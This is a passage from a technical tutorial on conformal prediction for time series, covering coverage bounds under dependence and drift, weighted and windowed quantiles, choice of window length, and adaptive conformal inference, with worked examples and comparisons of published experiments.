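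But no bound based on the same quantity could be much tighter for every series. Barber and Pananjady construct a stationary series that is usually a list of independent draws but, with a small probability, is a counter that rises by one at every step from a random starting point. The interval almost always misses when the series is a counter, because each new score is the largest so far. If one series in 100 is a counter, coverage falls from 90% to 89.1%, while the bound on the loss, $\min_\tau\{\tau/(n+1) + 2\beta(\tau)\}$, is at most 4 percentage points. In general, the bound is within a factor of $4/(1-\alpha)$ of the worst-case loss, or about 4.4 for 90% intervals.

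Dependence in this example never fades, because no gap is long enough to tell that the counter has stopped. The example therefore tests the mixing term of the bound. For dependence that ends after $t$ steps, the evidence that coverage losses grow like $t/n$ comes from the simulation.

Dependence can also raise coverage. If no two scores are equal, the same argument limits the excess:

$$P(Y_{n+1} \in C) \le \frac{\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil}{n+1} + \min_\tau\left\{\frac{\tau}{n+1} + \bar\Psi_\tau\right\}.$$

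For the moving-average errors with $t = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, coverage must lie between 89.0% and 91.0%.

### Forecasters that use past values

Most time series forecasters use lagged values, and this creates dependence between scores even when the data have none. Suppose the values are independent and someone forecasts each one by the value before it. Neighboring errors $Y_i - Y_{i-1}$ and $Y_{i+1} - Y_i$ both contain $Y_i$, so their correlation is −1/2. For a forecaster that looks back $L$ steps, the gap between the two stretches must be $L$ steps longer, and for a stationary series the largest loss becomes

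$$\min_\tau\left\{\frac{\tau + L}{n - L + 1} + 2\beta(\tau)\right\},$$

where $n$ now counts the calibration observations and $\beta$ describes the data instead of the scores. With 400 hours of calibration data and a forecaster that looks back 24 hours, the bound allows a loss of 24/377, or 6.4 points, even for independent data.

This version doesn't account for how much a good forecaster helps. In the autoregression with a known coefficient, the data are dependent but the scores are independent, so no coverage is lost. Applying the theorem directly to the scores gives the right answer, but in practice nobody knows the scores' switch coefficients.

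Splitting one series by date causes a different problem, because the model may fit the first calibration points unusually well. The proof handles this by discarding the first $\tau_*$ calibration scores, although the user keeps them. The bound becomes

$$\min_{\tau,\,\tau_*}\left\{\frac{L + \tau + \alpha\tau_*}{N + 1} + 2\big[\beta(\tau) + \beta(\tau_*)\big]\right\},$$

where $N = n_1 - L - \tau_*$ is the number of scores left from $n_1$ calibration observations. If the data depend on each other for ten steps, the forecaster uses no lags, and $n_1 = 1{,}000$, the largest loss rises from 1.00 to 1.11 points.

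For a stationary series and a fixed model, the theorem also applies to each interval from a moving window, with the window length in place of $n$. With a window of 100 scores and ten-step dependence, coverage could fall by up to 10/101, or 9.9 percentage points. The bounds do not apply to a model that is refitted as the series goes on. In their paper on New York loads, Zhai and colleagues also limit their coverage guarantees to a single split of a stationary series.

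### Two earlier approaches

*Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data*, by Oliveira, Orenstein, Ramos and Romano, proved an earlier guarantee for dependent data by a different method. It requires that, with high probability, the share of calibration scores below a fixed threshold is close to the true probability, and that a new observation is nearly independent of the training data. The loss of coverage is then at most the sum of the errors in these two approximations. For mixing series, this sum is of the order of $\sqrt{\tau/n}$ plus mixing terms, up to logarithmic factors. With $\tau = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the square root term is 10 percentage points, compared with one point in Barber and Pananjady's bound.

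The square root comes from requiring the calibration set to be representative. The quantile estimated from any single calibration set has an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, even if the scores are independent. For 1,000 independent scores, the formula still allows a coverage loss of about 6 percentage points. Marginal coverage averages over calibration sets, so errors in the two directions largely cancel, and the rank and switching proofs use this cancellation. The older approach still has an advantage, because its conditions also lead to guarantees for realized coverage.

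Oliveira and his coauthors found much better coverage in experiments than their bounds guarantee. They simulated an autoregression with 1,000 training points and 500 calibration points, and gave three kinds of model the latest 11 values as inputs. Over 10,000 simulations, coverage stayed above 89% for coefficients up to 0.99 and fell substantially only once the coefficient reached 0.999. With these inputs, the models could remove most of the dependence from the scores.

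Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2018), in *Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning*, change the method instead. They append candidate values to the series, cut it into blocks of successive observations, and rotate it one block at a time, moving the end to the front. A rotation keeps neighbors together except where the old end meets the old beginning. The candidate's p-value is the share of rotations whose final block scores at least as high as the original final block. To predict the next four hours together, a forecaster could use four-hour blocks, with the overall size of the four errors as the score. The smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of blocks, so a 90% prediction set needs at least ten blocks to exclude anything.

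Coverage is exact for exchangeable data. For dependent data it is approximate, and the theorem requires a form of mixing weaker than $\beta$-mixing and fitted errors that approach the true ones. Barber and Pananjady's bound requires no assumption about the quality of the forecaster. Their switched list is a rotation of the series with a gap cut out, but they use it only in the proof.

There is little evidence that blocks improve coverage in practice. Chernozhukov and colleagues found coverage close to 90% in simulations except when the errors had very high autocorrelation, but they used blocks of length one, which makes the method ordinary full conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* compared split conformal prediction with a version that uses blocks of two or three, on three stationary series with 300 calibration points each. On all three, split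 conformal prediction came very close to 90% coverage and the block version visibly undercovered.

### Series that never mix

Some series forget their past quickly in every practical sense and still fail to mix. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, give the example

$$Y_t = \frac{Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t}{2},$$

where each $\varepsilon_t$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In binary notation, each step shifts the digits of $Y$ one place to the right and puts a new random digit in front. The correlation between values halves with every step. But all the old digits are still there, further along, so anyone who knew $Y_t$ exactly could recover any earlier value. The mixing coefficient never falls, and a bound that relies on it promises nothing.

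Zhai and colleagues measure dependence by changing a single input. They replace one old $\varepsilon$ with a fresh draw and ask how likely this is to move a score $k$ steps later across a given threshold. Let $\theta_k$ be the square root of that probability, for the threshold where it is largest, and let $\Theta$ be the sum of all the $\theta_k$. In the example, changing a digit alters the value $k$ steps later by at most $2^{-k-1}$, so $\theta_k$ shrinks geometrically and $\Theta$ is at most 4.4. If $n$ is large enough, coverage differs from $1-\alpha$ by at most

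$$\frac{2}{n} + 3\left(\frac{\Theta^2}{4n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

This generality makes the bound loose. With $\Theta = 4.4$ and a 90% target, it applies only when there are at least about 39,000 scores, and with a million it still allows a coverage error of 5 percentage points. In 20,000 simulations of a closely related series, coverage was much closer to the target, at 88.8% with 32 calibration scores and 90.2% with 4,096. Exchangeable scores would have given 90.9% with 32.

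### Judging realized coverage

All of these bounds concern marginal coverage. A grid operator with a fixed calibration set sees only realized coverage, and may want to know whether a low figure means that something is wrong. If the scores are independent, and the operator uses the quantile of $n$ calibration scores for the next $m$ values, the standard error of realized coverage is approximately

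$$\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)\left(\frac1n + \frac1m\right)}.$$

The $1/n$ term reflects random variation in the calibration set, and the $1/m$ term reflects random variation in the new values. Suppose 85 of 100 intervals contained the value, against a target of 90%, and the calibration set had 500 scores. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.09 \times 0.012}$, or 3.3 points, so the shortfall is about 1.5 standard errors. Chance produces a deviation at least that large in either direction about 13% of the time. The corresponding guarantee from Oliveira and his coauthors is only that coverage should be above about 69% with 95% probability, which is too loose to help here.

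Positive dependence increases the standard error. Zhai and colleagues prove that for short-range dependence, realized coverage is still approximately normal around the target, but the sum of the covariances between hits at all time lags replaces $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in the variance. If the scores come from the autoregression with $\varphi = 0.8$ and a constant forecast, the standard error is about 1.8 times as large. The same 85% coverage is then only 0.8 standard errors below the target.

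The operator can estimate the sum from the calibration set:

1. Mark each calibration score as a hit if it is at most $\hat q$.
2. Cut the calibration set into blocks of successive scores and compute the share of hits in each.
3. Multiply the variance of these shares by the block length. For independent scores the result is close to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and for positively dependent ones it is larger, because hits and misses bunch within blocks.
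4. Put the result in place of $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in the formula for the standard error.

Zhai and colleagues tested this on two models of changing volatility. With calibration and test sets of about 524,000 each, a test at the 5% level that ignored dependence raised false alarms 16% of the time for one model and 32% for the other. The block estimate lowered these rates to 5.5% and 5.6%. With 512 scores, the block estimate gave rates of 11% and 13%, because eight blocks are too few to estimate a variance well. Using critical values from Student's t-distribution brought them down to 4.8% and 6.2%.

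### Long memory

The normal approximation can fail under long memory, where correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite (a Hurst exponent $H$ above 0.5). Zhai and colleagues work out the consequences for normally distributed residuals that are weighted sums of all past shocks.

Using absolute residuals as scores weakens the dependence. If the residuals have a small correlation $\rho$, their absolute values have a correlation proportional to $\rho^2$, because a common shift that makes positive errors larger makes negative errors smaller in size. Squaring a correlation that decays as a power of the lag doubles the decay exponent. Realized coverage therefore has a normal limit, with error shrinking like $1/\sqrt{n}$, when the Hurst exponent $H$ is below 0.75. At exactly 0.75 the limit is still normal, but the error shrinks slightly more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$. Above 0.75 the limit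 is no longer normal, and the error shrinks only like $n^{2H-2}$.

For $H = 0.9$, the exponent is −0.2, so reducing the error tenfold takes 100,000 times as much data. In simulations with about a million calibration scores and as many test values, the middle 95% of realized coverages ranged from 84.3% to 94.0%. The New York forecast errors have a median exponent of 0.749, which is near the boundary.

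The limiting distribution depends on the strength of the memory, so Zhai and colleagues estimate the distribution by block sampling. They slide a pair of short adjacent windows through the calibration set, calibrate on the first window and record the realized coverage on the second. They then rescale the thousands of resulting coverage errors to the full length of the data, using an estimate of the memory. The table gives false-alarm rates for tests at the 5% level with about a million scores in each set.

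| Hurst exponent | Block sampling | Bootstrap from blocks | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5.2% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.75 | 4.3% | 13.0% | 12.9% |
| 0.90 | 5.7% | 44.4% | 43.8% |

Both alternatives account for only part of the dependence. Block sampling also needs a lot of data. With 4,096 scores and $H = 0.9$, its false-alarm rate was 13.9%.

Zhai and colleagues applied the method to day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand in New England. They fitted a calendar correction on 2023 data, set the interval width on 2024 data and tested the intervals on 2025 data. The intervals were ±549 MW and contained 91.2% of the hourly values. If the scores were exchangeable, 95% of such test years would have coverage between 89.1% and 90.9%, so 91.2% would be abnormal. Block sampling gives a range of 84.4% to 93.5%, which includes 91.2%.

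The width of the second range depends heavily on the estimated memory, and two estimates in the study disagree. Hurst exponents computed from windows of 2,048 hours have a median of 0.63 and never exceed 0.69. The estimate used to scale the block-sampling range is equivalent to a Hurst exponent of about 0.87. With an exponent of 0.63, the range would be roughly half as wide, about 87% to 92%, and would still contain 91.2%.

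In New York's worst year, 2016, coverage was 83.3%, slightly below even the wider New England range. If the two grids are comparable, dependence could explain much of the shortfall but probably not all of it. The rest would have to come from changes in the error distribution.

### Misses that come together

Dependence can cluster the misses without changing average coverage. With the $\varphi = 0.8$ autoregression, a constant forecast and an interval with exactly 90% coverage, the probability of a miss is about 50% after a miss and less than 6% after a hit. Runs of misses last two steps on average, compared with 1.1 for independent misses. An operator who holds enough reserve for one bad hour may not have enough for several in a row.

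*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* describes how this happens with temperature. If the calibration set covers a long mild spell, its errors are small and the interval is narrow. When a heat spike arrives, the next day is likely to be hot too, so the forecast is likely to be too low again. Similarly, volatile days follow volatile days in stock returns, so errors can stay large for a while even if the forecast has no bias.

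Oliveira and his coauthors compared coverage in volatile and calm periods of minute-by-minute financial data from 2021, using a moving window of 500 scores and a 90% target. For Brent crude oil futures, coverage was 87.1% in volatile periods and 89.4% in calm ones. With a window of 5,000 scores, the figures were 89.3% and 90.0%. These gaps are modest, but each figure is an average over many separate episodes, so coverage in some of them could be much lower.

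Misses can cluster in space as well as in time. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026) put 90% intervals around forecasts on a global grid, calibrating each cell separately. After a miss on one day, the probability of a miss on the next was far above 10%, and far above its value when the author shuffled the days. At lead times of one to ten days, the misses varied as much as they would on a grid of about 250 to 430 independent cells, whereas independence between the actual cells would have given about 1,660. The share of forecasts whose intervals covered less than 88% of the grid rose from 10% at six hours ahead to 27% at ten days, although none covered less than 80%.

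## How much coverage drift costs, and how long the window should be

When the distribution of the scores changes over time, a longer calibration set can lower coverage, because more of its scores come from conditions that no longer hold. Zhai and colleagues dropped all the New York data from before the shift of January 2005. Most forecasters have no such clear cutoff date, so they give older scores less weight instead.

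### Weighted conformal quantiles

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each past score a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and the next score a weight of 1. Dividing by the total turns the weights into shares:

$$\tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{w_1 + \cdots + w_n + 1}, \qquad \tilde w_{n+1} = \frac{1}{w_1 + \cdots + w_n + 1}.$$

The next score is still unknown, so the method assigns its share of the total weight to infinity. The weighted conformal quantile is the smallest value for which the scores at or below it have shares that sum to at least $1-\alpha$. Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary recipe.

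A common choice is $w_i = \rho^{\,n+1-i}$ with $\rho$ below 1, so each step back in time multiplies the weight by $\rho$. In the worked example, the ten scores arrived in the order 2, 5, 1, 4, 8, 3, 6, 12, 7, 9. With $\rho = 0.9$, the infinite entry gets 14.6% of the total weight and the 12 gets 10.6%. Together they exceed the allowed 20%, so the quantile is 12 instead of 9, and a forecast of 100 gives the interval 88 to 112.

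With $\rho = 0.8$, the infinite entry alone has 21.9% of the total weight, so the interval is the whole number line. For a 90% target, the interval can be finite only if $\rho$ is above 0.9.

### The swap bound

Let $S$ be the list of all $n+1$ scores and $S^{(i)}$ the same list with $S_i$ and $S_{n+1}$ swapped. Barber and colleagues prove that

$$P(Y_{n+1} \in C) \ge 1 - \alpha - \sum_{i=1}^n \tilde w_i\, d_{TV}\big(S, S^{(i)}\big),$$

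where $d_{TV}$ is total variation distance. The bound holds for scores with any joint distribution. If the scores are exchangeable, every distance is zero, so weights fixed in advance cost no coverage. The proof extends the rank proof:

1. Draw a random position $K$ that equals $i$ with probability $\tilde w_i$, independently of the data, and swap the score at that position with the newest one.
2. Suppose the interval misses, so the new score exceeds the weighted quantile. Compared with the list that has infinity in last place, the swapped list only moves weight from infinity to finite scores, because no past score weighs more than the newest. Its quantile is therefore no higher, and the new score, now in position $K$, exceeds that quantile too.
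3. In any list, the positions whose scores exceed the weighted quantile have a total share of at most $\alpha$. Call them the high positions.
4. The chance of a miss is therefore at most the sum over $i$ of $\tilde w_i$ times the probability that position $i$ is high in $S^{(i)}$. Replacing $S^{(i)}$ with $S$ changes each probability by at most $d_{TV}(S, S^{(i)})$. After the replacement, the sum is the average share of the high positions, which is at most $\alpha$.

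If there are no ties, coverage can exceed $1-\alpha$ by at most the same sum plus $\tilde w_{n+1}$.

The bound works better for drift than for dependence. In an autocorrelated series, moving the newest score to an old position puts it between unrelated neighbors, and this change is easy to detect however long the record is. The distances in the bound therefore stay large, even though Barber and Pananjady's switch coefficients show that little coverage is lost.

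The weights must not depend on the scores. Barber and colleagues note that the bound extends to weights chosen from the data if each distance is conditional on the weights, but *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) points out that nobody can compute those conditional distances from a single stream.

### A short window against a long one

In Angelopoulos and Bates's formulation, a moving window gives weight 1 to the latest $m$ scores and 0 to the rest. Each score in the window has a normalized weight of $1/(m+1)$, and the weighted quantile equals the conformal quantile of the window.

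For independent data, the swap distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two swapped scores. Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.0002 in total variation per step. A score from $j$ steps ago then has a swap distance of at most $0.0004j$, and the loss of coverage is at most

$$\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{j=1}^{m} 0.0004\,j = 0.0002\,m.$$

The drift bound is 1 percentage point for a window of 50 and 10 points for a window of 500, but the shorter window gives a noisier quantile estimate. The table compares this bound with the standard deviation of calibration-conditional coverage, calculated from the Beta distribution for independent scores with no drift and a 90% target.

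| Window | Largest loss from drift | Standard deviation from calibration noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 point | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 2 points | 3.0 points |
| 200 | 4 points | 2.1 points |
| 500 | 10 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 20 points | 0.9 points |

The actual loss is usually smaller than the bound. If the errors are normal and their standard deviation grows by about 0.04% per step, the distribution of the absolute errors moves by roughly 0.0002 per step. A window of 500 then gives about 86% coverage, a loss of 4 points instead of the bound's 10. If the errors shrink at that rate, coverage rises above 90%, but the bound doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

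Smoothly decaying weights do about as well as a window under steady drift. Barber and colleagues define the effective sample size of a set of weights as $(\sum w_i + 1)^2 / (\sum w_i^2 + 1)$, which is $m+1$ for a window of $m$ scores and close to $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ for decaying weights on a long record. With $\rho = 0.98$, the effective sample size is 99 and the drift bound is 2 points, both the same as for a window of 98 scores.

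If the distribution jumped $k$ steps ago and has been stable since, a window of at most $k$ scores loses no coverage, while decaying weights can lose up to $\rho^k$. For $\rho = 0.99$, that is up to 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 after 300.

### Four sources of error and the two-thirds rule

Halkiewicz studies scores that both drift and depend on one another. The assumption about drift is that the distributions of two scores $j$ steps apart in a record of length $T$ differ by at most $L(j/T)^\beta$, where $L$ is the amount of drift and $\beta$ its smoothness. Smooth, roughly linear drift corresponds to $\beta = 1$. The resulting bound on the distance between coverage and its target has four terms:

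- noise in the quantile, of order $1/\sqrt m$, which is larger when neighboring scores are dependent,
- an approximation error from treating the quantile as a simple average, which shrinks faster than the noise,
- drift within the window, at most $L(m/T)^\beta$,
- error in the fitted forecasting model, which does not depend on the window.

Only the noise and the drift matter for the choice of $m$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\Gamma$ for the size of the noise, the user wants to minimize

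$$\frac{\Gamma}{\sqrt m} + \frac{Lm}{T}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad m = \left(\frac{\Gamma\, T}{2L}\right)^{2/3}.$$

The best window therefore grows like $T^{2/3}$, and the remaining error shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$. For a year of hourly data, $T^{2/3}$ is about 425 hours, or 18 days, but the best window is that length times the unknown factor $(\Gamma/2L)^{2/3}$. If dependence fades very slowly, the noise shrinks more slowly and the window's exponent rises above 2/3.

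This rule assumes that the total drift over the whole record is fixed, so a longer record (a larger $T$) means slower drift per step. If a grid operator's record grows from one year to two while conditions keep changing at the same speed, the operator has no reason to lengthen the window.

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift*, express the rule in terms of the drift per step. If the cumulative probabilities of the scores change by at most $\Delta$ per step, the best window length is of order $\Delta^{-2/3}$, regardless of the length of the record. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound for a 90% target and a window of $m$ scores is $(m-1)\Delta + 0.3/\sqrt m$. For $\Delta = 0.0002$, the bound is smallest when the window has about 80 scores. If the drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times as long.

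### Why the noise does not contradict exact coverage

A noise term of order $1/\sqrt m$ seems to conflict with the rank proof, which gives a coverage of exactly $k/(m+1)$ for exchangeable scores without ties. For 100 independent scores from one distribution, Halkiewicz's noise term is at least 5 points, but by the rank proof the plain quantile in that method has a coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, less than 1 point from the target.

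The noise affects calibration-conditional coverage but largely cancels in marginal coverage, as with the square-root bound of Oliveira and his coauthors. Han and colleagues bound coverage conditional on the calibration data, so the noise belongs in their result. Halkiewicz's theorem is about marginal coverage, but its proof averages the quantile's absolute error, so positive and negative errors cannot cancel.

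If only marginal coverage matters, the swap bound favors the shortest window that gives a finite interval. With nine scores and a drift of 0.0002 per step, the coverage loss is at most 0.18 percentage points. Few forecasters would want that window, because its calibration-conditional coverage has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. A longer window makes coverage and width steadier from one calibration set to the next.

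Halkiewicz also states that no procedure can get marginal coverage closer to its target than order $T^{-1/3}$ for all series with smooth drift. This can't be right as stated, because the forecaster with the ten-sided die has marginal coverage of exactly 90% for every series. Such a limit is plausible only for calibration-conditional coverage.

### Tests of the window rule

Halkiewicz compared a moving window with the full history of scores on six real series: US inflation and unemployment, the S&P 500 and VIX indices, the Polish stock index WIG20, and European electricity load. Testing each series with two forecasting models at three horizons (1, 5 and 22 steps) gave 36 comparisons. The moving window had the better Winkler score in 31 of them, with a median improvement of 12.3% in those cases. Full history scored better only for one-step forecasts of the macroeconomic series, where drift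 is slow.

The moving window improved on the full history mostly because its intervals adapted better to calm and volatile periods. Its average coverage one step ahead was 89.3%, compared with 90.1% for the full history. At 22 months ahead, the moving window covered only 81% of unemployment figures with one model and 82% with the other. Halkiewicz attributes the low coverage to a forecasting model that is wrong at long horizons.

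The best windows were often far from $T^{2/3}$:

| Series | $T^{2/3}$ | Best window |
|---|---|---|
| US inflation | 61 | 258 |
| US unemployment | 64 | 212 |
| S&P 500 | 338 | 17 |
| WIG20 | 347 | 17 |
| Electricity load | 377 | 1,748 |

For the stock indices, 17 was the shortest window tried, so the optimum may be even shorter. The rule describes how the window should grow, but using it to calculate the window's length would have given an answer wrong by a factor of 3 to 20 on these series.

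To test the growth rate, Halkiewicz found the best window for 93 series from the M4 forecasting competition, each with about 20 to 9,000 observations. Regressing the logarithm of the best window on the logarithm of $T$ gave a slope of 0.776, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.710 to 0.841, which excludes 2/3. Allowing a separate level for yearly, quarterly, monthly, weekly and daily series lowered the slope to 0.614, with an interval of 0.424 to 0.805.

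That agreement is weak evidence for the rule. The search considered only windows between 0.1 and 4 times $T^{2/3}$, so even windows picked at random from that range would give a slope near 2/3. Within individual frequencies, the slope ranged from 0.24 for weekly series to 1.48 for quarterly ones.

### Letting the data choose

Since the constants are unknown, Halkiewicz recommends trying about 30 window lengths on held-out errors and keeping the one with the lowest Winkler score. Han and colleagues choose a new window at every step. For each candidate, they compute the quantile and find the share of scores below it in each shorter window. If a share is further from 90% than noise can explain, they count the excess as an estimate of drift. They pick the window with the smallest sum of estimated drift and noise. This window is provably as good as the best window in hindsight, up to constants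 and logarithms.

The tests used simulated data with and without drift, and 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai over 826 weeks. Each period brought several new observations. The table shows how far coverage was from 90% on average, in percentage points, for forecasts from a model trained on the latest period only.

| Window, in periods | Simulated, no drift | Simulated, drift | Dubai apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
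| 1 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Chosen from the data | 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

The chosen window was not the best in either drifting case, but it was close to the best in all three cases. Any fixed window that did well without drift did badly when there was drift.

Han and colleagues also report that decaying weights did worse than their method, but those figures are hard to believe. With $\rho = 0.25$, about three quarters of the weight falls on the latest week, so the Dubai error should be close to the 6.3 points of a one-week window. The reported error is 4.6 points, almost the same as for the full history. The experiment probably did not apply the weights as described.

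Other methods look for the moment when the distribution changed. *SPACE* (2026) extends the window backward step by step and stops when a test rejects that the added scores come from the same regime as the most recent ones. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) restarts the calibration set when it detects drift but still trains the model on all the older data. Both methods need enough scores after the change to detect it.

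### Dividing by predicted volatility

When the size of the errors changes but the shape of their distribution stays the same, the forecaster can remove the drift from the scores instead of shortening the window. Halkiewicz divides each absolute error by a volatility forecast from a GARCH model, which predicts the variance of the next error from recent squared errors and past variances. This is the same as the split recipe's score with an estimated spread, except that the spread now changes over time.

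If every error is a predictable volatility times a random term whose distribution never changes, the scaled scores do not drift. The drift term is then zero, and the best window is the full history. In the earlier example, where the errors are normal and their standard deviation grows steadily, perfect scaling would recover all 4 points of coverage lost with the window of 500. In practice, the volatility forecast has its own errors, which add to the bound.

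Halkiewicz's experiments provide little evidence of how well this works. One of the two forecasting models produced no volatility forecasts, so its scaled and unscaled intervals were identical. With the other model, scaling slightly narrowed the intervals for the stock indices at the same coverage. On the electricity series, the volatility forecasts failed numerically.

### Updating the model as well as the quantile

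A window or a set of weights changes only the width of the interval. If the forecasting model is out of date, the quantile has to grow to cover its errors. Barber and colleagues tested this on 3,444 half-hourly readings of electricity transfers between New South Wales and Victoria, taken between 9:00 and 12:00 in the late 1990s. They used full conformal prediction with linear regression, a target of 90%, and weights with $\rho = 0.99$. One version also gave recent observations more weight in the regression. It swapped the newest observation with a randomly drawn one before each fit, which keeps the guarantee for a model that depends on the order of the data.

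| Method | Coverage | Mean width | Coverage, shuffled data | Mean width, shuffled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% | 0.639 |
| Weighted quantile | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% | 0.652 |
| Weighted quantile and weighted regression | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% | 0.663 |

As with the postal images, the unweighted method lost coverage because of the order of the data. It covered 85.2% in the original order and 89.9% after shuffling. Most of that loss came in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier. Weighting the quantile nearly restored the target coverage but widened the intervals. Weighting the regression too gave the narrowest intervals of the three methods. On the shuffled data, the weights made the intervals 2% to 4% wider.

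*Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler, 2026) repeats the comparison on seven streams with methods that need much less computation, because they score each observation once, before the model learns from it. The updated model is a linear regression with an effective memory of about 111 observations, while the static model weights all past observations equally. Each cell gives coverage and mean width, with width in the units of the stream.

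| Stream | Static model, equal weights | Static model, weighted quantile | Updated model, weighted quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, two sudden changes | 84.4%, 6.26 | 89.1%, 7.13 | 90.3%, 4.20 |
| Simulated, gradual drift | 83.6%, 3.73 | 88.6%, 4.30 | 89.8%, 3.36 |
| Electricity transfers | 87.0%, 0.594 | 89.1%, 0.606 | 89.3%, 0.509 |
| Household energy use | 92.0%, 356 | 90.6%, 309 | 91.1%, 286 |
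| Beijing air pollution | 88.3%, 191 | 89.9%, 196 | 90.0%, 148 |
| Daily bicycle rentals | 74.0%, 3,640 | 83.6%, 4,078 | 86.2%, 3,190 |

With the static model, the weighted quantile reached about 89% coverage after the sudden changes, but its intervals were 70% wider than those of the updated model. On the seventh stream, which had no drift, all methods covered 89% to 90% with nearly equal widths, so forgetting old data had almost no effect on coverage or width.

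The updated model's results were also close to those of a weighted version of full conformal prediction. On the streams of 2,000 observations or more, it took less than 0.1 milliseconds per step, while the weighted version took 43 to 149. Even full conformal prediction covered only 86.7% of the bicycle data, a series of 731 days with a strong trend.

All these models are linear and have few coefficients, so 111 observations are enough to fit them. A neural network would forget old data more slowly or fit worse, which could shrink the advantage.

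### A break at the next step

No choice of window or weights protects against a change that starts with the next observation. If the next score comes from a distribution that doesn't overlap the old ones, every swap distance is 1, and the swap bound guarantees no coverage. Barber and colleagues point out that no other method could guarantee coverage here either. The data so far look the same whether or not a break comes next, so any method gives the same interval in both cases. To guarantee 90% coverage after every possible break, a method would have to give infinitely long intervals at least 90% of the time.

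Weights help only when part of the record resembles what comes next. In a test on the 2020 US presidential election, Barber and colleagues used data from 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in Democratic votes in 1,957 other counties. With equal weights, the intervals covered 74.3% of the outcomes. Giving more weight to counties with a similar population raised coverage to 82.0%, and also weighting the regression raised it to 84.0%, still below the 90% target.

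The window length determines how long the misses last after a break. Suppose a power plant closes and every later error is larger than any before it. With a 90% target, a window of 500 scores needs 50 new errors before the intervals widen to the new level, compared with ten for a window of 100. For hourly forecasts, the 500-score window can produce about two days of intervals that all miss.

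## Adjusting the error level after each hit or miss

A moving window reacts to a break only through the new scores that enter it. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) responds to the misses themselves. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the target $\alpha$ fixed but compute each interval with a working error level $\alpha_t$. They lower this level after every miss, which widens the next interval, and raise it after every hit:

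$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, $\gamma$ is a step size chosen by the user, and the starting level $\alpha_1$ is usually $\alpha$. A miss lowers the level by $\gamma(1-\alpha)$ and a hit raises it by $\gamma\alpha$. With a 90% target, nine hits undo one miss, so the level has no net change only if one interval in ten misses.

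The interval comes from the split recipe with $\alpha_t$ in place of $\alpha$. It is the whole number line when $\alpha_t$ is too low for the number of scores, and empty when $\alpha_t$ is 1 or more.

The ten sorted scores from the worked example are 1 to 9 and 12, and this calibration set stays fixed. The target error level is 0.2. With a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers the level by 0.04 and each hit raises it by 0.01. This step size is large, but it makes the changes easy to see.

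| Step | Working level | Rank | Quantile | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 9 | 9 | 15 | miss |
| 2 | 0.16 | 10 | 12 | 14 | miss |
| 3 | 0.12 | 10 | 12 | 7 | hit |
| 4 | 0.13 | 10 | 12 | 13 | miss |
| 5 | 0.09 | 11 | infinite | 6 | hit |
| 6 | 0.10 | 10 | 12 | 10 | hit |

After the third miss the level is below 1/11, so ten scores no longer give a finite interval. The interval becomes the whole number line, which always contains the next value, so the level rises again. At step 6 the score of 10 is a hit, but it would have been a miss under the ordinary recipe, whose quantile is 9.

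The set of calibration scores can be updated along with the error level. In their tests on stock volatility, Gibbs and Candès took each quantile from the latest 1,250 scores and used a step size of 0.005. With the same step size and a window of 500 scores, the run of misses after the power plant closes would shorten from 50 to 16, because the working level falls while the new scores enter the window.

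### The long-run guarantee

Let $M_T$ be the number of misses in the first $T$ steps. Adding up all the updates gives $\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma(\alpha T - M_T)$, or

$$\frac{M_T}{T} - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The left side is the realized share of misses minus the target. It must be small for large $T$ if the working level cannot wander far, and three steps show that it cannot:

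1. If $\alpha_t$ is 0 or less, the interval is the whole number line and the level rises. The level can therefore fall only from a positive value, and by less than $\gamma$, so it never drops below $-\gamma$.
2. If $\alpha_t$ is 1 or more, the empty interval must miss and the level falls. By the same reasoning, the level never exceeds $1+\gamma$.
3. The levels $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_{T+1}$ therefore differ by at most $\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma$.

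Dividing by $\gamma T$ gives the guarantee:

$$\left|\frac{M_T}{T} - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

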